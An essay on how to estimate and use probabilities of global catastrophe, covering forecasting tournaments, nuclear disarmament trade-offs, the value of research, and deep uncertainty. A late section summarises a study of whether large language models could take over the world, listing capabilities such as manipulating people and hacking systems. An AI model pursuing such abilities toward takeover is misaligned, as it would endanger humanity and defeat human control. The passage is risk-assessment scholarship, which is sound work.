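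Training also takes little effort. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that most people can become well calibrated in a few hours with free tools, so that the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. They also cite evidence that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved forecasts. Few of the people whose estimates they reviewed reported any such training.

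Baum's trade-off between quality and effort applies less widely than it might seem, because so much published work falls short of what its own method allows. Such work could be improved with little extra effort, so a lack of money or time is a poor excuse. But these easy gains soon run out. A few hours of practice can teach people to admit how little they know about the collapse of civilisation, but to learn how a collapse would unfold, they need models, data or long discussions with specialists.

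David Manheim's unpublished 2018 study shows what more careful questioning can add. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that this could happen. He pointed to other natural catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same, and had them imagine what properties it would need. Most then gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always be sufficient. A simple survey would probably have recorded only the initial dismissals.

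### Forecasting tournaments and artificial intelligence

Beard and colleagues particularly wanted more structured elicitation on AI, because every AI estimate in their review, which included the superintelligence fault tree, relied at least partly on opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative.

A large exercise in elicitation took place between June and October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, exchanged written arguments, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They defined a catastrophe as the death of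 at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which need not involve the collapse of civilisation. The median forecasts for the period to 2100 were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views closer. Structured elicitation made the disagreement clearer and better documented, but outsiders still could not tell from it whom to believe.

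One way to decide is to compare forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, did this in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Across all subjects, it found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6 per cent.

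These results are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to trust them less on how dangerous it will be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI reaches some dangerous level of ability this century and a 2 per cent chance of extinction if it does, or 0.4 per cent in total. Rapid progress could justify raising the first figure to 100 per cent at most, which would bring the total to 2 per cent. Raising the total further would require a higher second figure, and success in a mathematics contest does not show whether people would lose control of such an AI or survive if they did.

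Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to 2100. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy dropped significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead, and that there is no obvious way to find out how short-term success relates to long-term success. Waiting until 2100 would also do little to show which group was right. The experts put the chance that AI will not cause extinction by then at 97 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 99.6 per cent. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, Bayes' theorem implies that the odds favouring the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' should rise by less than 3 per cent.

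## Deciding when a probability is needed

A dispute about a probability matters only if settling it would change what somebody does, and Baum's third claim is that it often would not. He had already distinguished decisions that require a numerical probability from those that don't in his 2019 essay on analysing global catastrophic risks.

Baum's simplest example is turning off the light when leaving a room. This very slightly reduces the risk from global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so people can decide to do it without knowing how likely civilisation is to collapse.

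Larger measures can also be easy to judge if they reduce several risks at once. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, give the example of spare capacity in supply chains, which would help people through many kinds of disaster. If one measure reduces two risks, it matters less which is larger. The size of the risks still matters when the measure competes with others for money.

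One of Baum's examples of a decision that may need numbers is how to divide scarce funds and political attention. But knowing the probability of each catastrophe is not enough, because a large risk may be hard to reduce. Suppose one programme would remove a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, and another, at the same cost, would remove half of a 1 per cent risk. The first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.5, so the second programme is the better use of the money.

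Numbers also matter when an action reduces one risk and increases another. Nuclear power can limit global warming by replacing fossil fuels, but it can also help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Restricting advanced AI might prevent one catastrophe but deprive people of technology that could prevent others. Even then, a better option may make the calculation unnecessary. Baum's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, from GCRI, points out that energy conservation and renewable energy reduce the risk from climate change without spreading nuclear technology. If they are clearly preferable to nuclear power, nobody has to work out which of its effects is larger.

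### Nuclear disarmament

Supporters of rapid nuclear disarmament stress how terrible a nuclear war would be. Opponents argue that the fear of such a war prevents major wars from starting. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, observes that both could be right without settling which policy is safer. That depends on whether nuclear weapons make war less frequent by enough to make up for making it more severe.

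In terms of Baum's formula, disarmament might raise P1, the probability of a major war, and lower P2, the probability that such a war brings down civilisation. Take invented figures for some fixed period. With nuclear deterrence, P1 is 0.20 and P2 is 0.15, so the risk is 3 per cent. Disarmament lowers P2 to 0.05:

| Policy | P1 | P2 | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3% |
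| Disarmament, war no more likely | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Disarmament, war twice as likely | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Disarmament, war three times as likely | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3% |

Disarmament reduces the risk unless it makes war more than three times as likely. The limit is three because P2 falls to a third of its former value, and it would be the same whether P1 started at 0.02 or 0.002. An analyst with good evidence about the two ratios could therefore say which policy is safer without knowing how likely war is.

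The ratios do not show how much the choice matters. A fall from 3 to 1 per cent would justify far more effort than a fall from 0.003 to 0.001 per cent, although both cut the risk by two-thirds. A government choosing between spending on disarmament and on pandemics needs at least a rough idea of the absolute probabilities.

The calculation also leaves out major wars that civilisation would survive. If disarmament doubled the probability of war, existential risk would fall from 3 to 2 per cent, but the probability of such a war would rise from 17 to 38 per cent. It could still kill tens of millions of people. Someone who gives those deaths enough weight could reasonably prefer deterrence despite its higher existential risk.

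In 2015 Baum concluded that rapid disarmament would be safer, mainly because a nuclear winter would be so severe. By 2018 he was no longer convinced, partly because the earlier analysis had not considered the different ways civilisation might develop in the long term. He still thought the question needed a quantitative answer, but allowed that finding one might be impossible.

### What better information is worth

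Since a good estimate can take years of work, analysts also need a way to decide whether to start. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), on global catastrophic risk, measures the value of research by how much it improves later decisions. Barrett compares options by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. If all catastrophes count as equally bad, this comparison doesn't require the usual step of putting a price on the lives saved. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity.

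The most that research is worth, in Barrett's method, is the amount that would make the whole plan, research included, exactly as cost-effective as acting without it:

value of research = cost of the option chosen without research × (risk reduction with research ÷ risk reduction without research) − cost of the option chosen with research

In an invented example, a funder can choose between two $100 million projects. Project A would certainly lower the annual probability of catastrophe by 3 in a million. Project B has a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by 6 in a million and otherwise does nothing, so its average reduction is 2.4 in a million. Without research, the funder chooses A. If research could reveal whether B works, the funder would choose B when it does and A when it does not, for an average reduction of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3, or 4.2 in a million. The research is therefore worth up to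 $100 million × (4.2 ÷ 3) − $100 million, or $40 million. If B could never lower the probability by more than 2 in a million, the research would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose A regardless of the result.

Barrett applied the method to two real proposals, using deliberately simple assumptions. One is to track and deflect asteroids. The other is to store a year's food for all of humanity, at about 70 cents per person per day, which could help people survive the loss of harvests after an asteroid or comet impact or a nuclear war. These are the average results:

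| Measure | Assumed cost | Cut in annual risk per $1 billion, with nuclear war included | The same, with nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking and deflection | $7.5 billion | 40 in a billion | 40 in a billion |
| Food stockpile | $1,800 billion | 100 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

An analyst who studied only asteroids and comets would recommend tracking and deflection with near certainty. When nuclear war is included, the stockpile does better on average, but there is still a 20 per cent chance that tracking is better. Barrett put the value of perfect information at $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it. These are upper limits on the value of a real study, since none removes all doubt.

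Under the same assumptions, the two measures are equally cost-effective if nuclear war has about a 0.013 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Barrett's range for this probability runs from 0 to 0.1 per cent. Its most likely value, 0.01 per cent, is just below the break-even point and favours asteroid tracking, while its average, about 0.037 per cent, favours the stockpile. A funder who had only a single "best estimate" could choose either measure, depending on whether that estimate was the most likely value or the average.

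A break-even value is much easier to work with than an exact probability. The fault tree for accidental war between the United States and Russia gave a median probability of 0.9 per cent per year, assuming leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. If that is right, the stockpile is the better choice as long as more than about 1.5 per cent of such wars would cause a global catastrophe. Analysts who disagree widely about the true share might still agree that it is higher than 1.5 per cent.

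The result also depends on how well the stockpile would work. Barrett assumed that it would prevent between 10 and 90 per cent of the catastrophes. If it prevented only 10 per cent, the break-even probability would rise to about 0.07 per cent, nearly twice Barrett's average for nuclear war, and asteroid tracking would be the better choice. A study of whether governments could distribute stored food after a war might therefore be as useful as another study of how likely war is.

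### The objection from deep uncertainty

These calculations assume that analysts can list the options and possible outcomes and put at least a range on each probability. Under deep uncertainty, they may be unable to. A range for the probability of nuclear war doesn't help with a catastrophe nobody has thought of, and analysts who compare only two policies won't find out whether a third would be better.

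In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk, which they call the techno-utopian approach, is too flawed and risky to rely on. Because people are also uncertain about what is morally right, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to use more diverse definitions and methods, and they propose deliberative democratic processes. This challenges expected-value reasoning because someone has to supply the values as well as the probabilities, and a small group of researchers has no special authority to do that for everyone else.

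Expected values are also hard to compare when the stakes are extreme. Baum and Barrett accept that if there is any chance of an infinitely valuable future, reducing the risk of catastrophe arguably has infinite expected value. But then a tiny reduction has the same expected value as a large one, so expected value can't be used to rank them. Barrett's cost-effectiveness method avoids this problem by cancelling out the value of the future, although Baum and Barrett note that it is debatable whether an infinite value can be cancelled.

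Baum and Barrett also describe a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing human extinction. Many writers would choose the second because so many future lives depend on it. Baum and Barrett think this is not obviously right, since saving one person may also have effects that last into the distant future. A better estimate of the probability of extinction would not settle that question.

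The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more specifically to using forecasts of human extinction from AI in policymaking. It also acknowledges that governments may have to act before there is concrete evidence but cannot take every speculative danger, such as an alien invasion, seriously. A government that regulates AI but ignores aliens has already judged AI to be the more credible threat. It can make that judgement without a number, but it should still be able to explain it.

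The best reply to these objections is that many decisions require much less than a precise probability. In the disarmament example, a panel might disagree about whether disarmament would make war 1.2 or 2.5 times as likely. Every figure in that range is below the break-even value of three, so the disagreement would not affect the choice. If the range ran from 1.5 to 10, the analysis would not settle the choice, but it would show which question was most worth studying. Analysts can then change the other assumptions, including the threshold for catastrophe, and see whether the preferred option stays the same.

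This reply works much better for uncertain numbers than for possibilities the analysis has missed. For those, it makes sense to favour measures that would help in many disasters, such as food reserves and spare capacity in supply chains. Baum and Barrett think greater resilience would reduce most global catastrophic risks, except those in which the initial disaster kills everyone. But $1.8 trillion spent on food can't be spent on anything else, so somebody still has to decide whether the protection is worth it.

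Baum does not claim that analysts can quantify everything. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* describes an "intermediate approach" in which the institute quantifies a risk only when it has a sufficiently rigorous basis. This is prudent, but numbers are most needed for decisions that would lower the risk of one catastrophe while raising the risk of another, and some of these decisions, such as whether to restrict advanced AI, involve the risks that are hardest to quantify.

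The right kind of estimate also depends on the context, as Beard and colleagues note in their rejoinder. A researcher choosing what to study next can use a rough personal estimate, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. The same estimate would be a poor basis for a treaty or a ban, where people who lose out can fairly ask how the researcher arrived at it. A ratio may be enough for choosing between two policies, while a safety rule may need an upper limit that is unlikely to be too low. An estimate made for one of these purposes can mislead people who use it for another.

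### Artificial intelligence with and without numbers

Baum later assessed a risk from AI without calculating its probability. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, examined whether systems like ChatGPT could take control of the world with catastrophic results. From earlier theoretical work, he drew up seven characteristics that an AI might need:

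- It can increase its own intelligence.
- It can plan strategically against opponents.
- It can manipulate people.
- It can hack into computer systems.
- It can develop new technology.
- It can do economically productive work.
- It has goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover.

Baum then compared the list with published evidence about existing language models. His model of the risk multiplies two factors. One represents whether an AI could take over and depends on the six abilities, and the other depends on the AI's goals. He did not put numbers on either because the theory of AI takeover is so uncertain. The seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, and even the designers of language models do not fully understand how the models work inside.

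Baum concluded that the models of the time appeared to fall well short of what a takeover might require. He saw some risk from future models, because experts disagreed about the limits of the underlying technology and existing models had shown surprising abilities. He recommended that those who govern AI watch for the seven characteristics and be ready to act more aggressively if warning signs appear. He thought such action might be unwarranted until then.

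Baum's description of what models can do is now out of date. Models have become far better at programming, finding security flaws and doing original research, which bears directly on at least three of the abilities in his list. The 2024 finding is therefore not a good reason for reassurance about current models, although these improvements do not show that any model could combine the abilities to take over the world, or that it has goals that would lead it to try. By Baum's advice, such changes call for a new assessment and possibly for stricter rules.

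The advice to watch for warning signs is useful without a probability because it ties action to something people can observe. Someone still has to decide in advance which signs would justify which measures. The advice also depends on the signs appearing early enough and on outsiders seeing them, but Baum notes that developers do not always disclose the relevant details of their models.

A regulator could instead set a maximum tolerable risk and require developers to show, by modelling, that their systems stay below it. This would require a probability, and the regulator would have to specify whether to use the median, the mean or another figure. The nuclear fault tree, under the assumption that leaders might believe a false alarm only in a crisis, gave a median annual probability of 0.3 per cent and a mean of 1 per cent. If the limit were 0.5 per cent, the mean would exceed it even though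 the median would not. Developers would also have an interest in choosing favourable inputs for their models, so an independent body would need to check those inputs.

The limit is a political and moral choice. Barrett cites a proposal by Bruce Tonn for an acceptable annual probability of 10⁻²⁰, or 1 in 100 quintillion. Baum puts the risk from nearby stellar explosions alone at 3 in a billion per year, which is 300 billion times higher. Nobody could use a model of AI to credibly show that a risk is as low as Tonn's limit, because the chance of a mistake in the model would be vastly greater than the limit. A usable limit has to be high enough that someone can test whether a system meets it.

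### Analysis without an audience

In many other fields, decision-makers commission risk analyses because they want to use the results, but hardly anyone does so for global catastrophes. Baum explains that agencies usually have to deal with local and more probable dangers, and that the leaders of nuclear-armed states tend not to think in terms of risk analysis. Without such commissions, analysts often choose their own topics because they care about the risk.

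One early study did have an obvious use. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found this unlikely but did not definitively rule it out. Baum suggests that the test might not have gone ahead if they had found it more likely.

In 2018, Baum concluded that the main obstacle to reducing the risk of nuclear war had become the failure to use analysis in decisions, rather than a lack of analysis. He advised people working on the risk to put more effort into reaching decision-makers. In GCRI's article on risk and decision analysis, he admits that he has spent too much time on research and too little talking to the people who might use it. He partly blames funders and universities, which reward publications. He recommends starting with a small analysis and consulting decision-makers before committing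 to a larger one.

Sometimes presenting the findings directly is enough. Mikhail Gorbachev reported that research on nuclear winter influenced him to act on nuclear weapons. That research covered the effects of a war, not its probability, so its influence on him did not depend on the kind of estimate that Baum and Beard and colleagues discuss.

Where people are less receptive, Baum recommends "mainstreaming", a technique he takes from specialists in natural hazards. They found that communities in danger often cared more about economic development, so they built protection against disasters into development plans. Similarly, Baum and Barrett suggest raising the risks of superintelligent AI in discussions about automation and unemployment. Some measures can be promoted without mentioning catastrophe. For example, people may cycle to work for their health and save energy in the process.

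This approach works best for measures that serve several aims at once, which are also the ones that least need a probability. It is harder to apply to disarmament, where the benefits are in dispute. But governments on both sides of that debate already say they want to prevent a devastating war, so an analyst does not have to convince them that the collapse of civilisation matters. Baum would expect them to want an analysis of whether nuclear weapons make the world safer, but he found that they had mostly argued about parts of the question without seriously trying to answer it.
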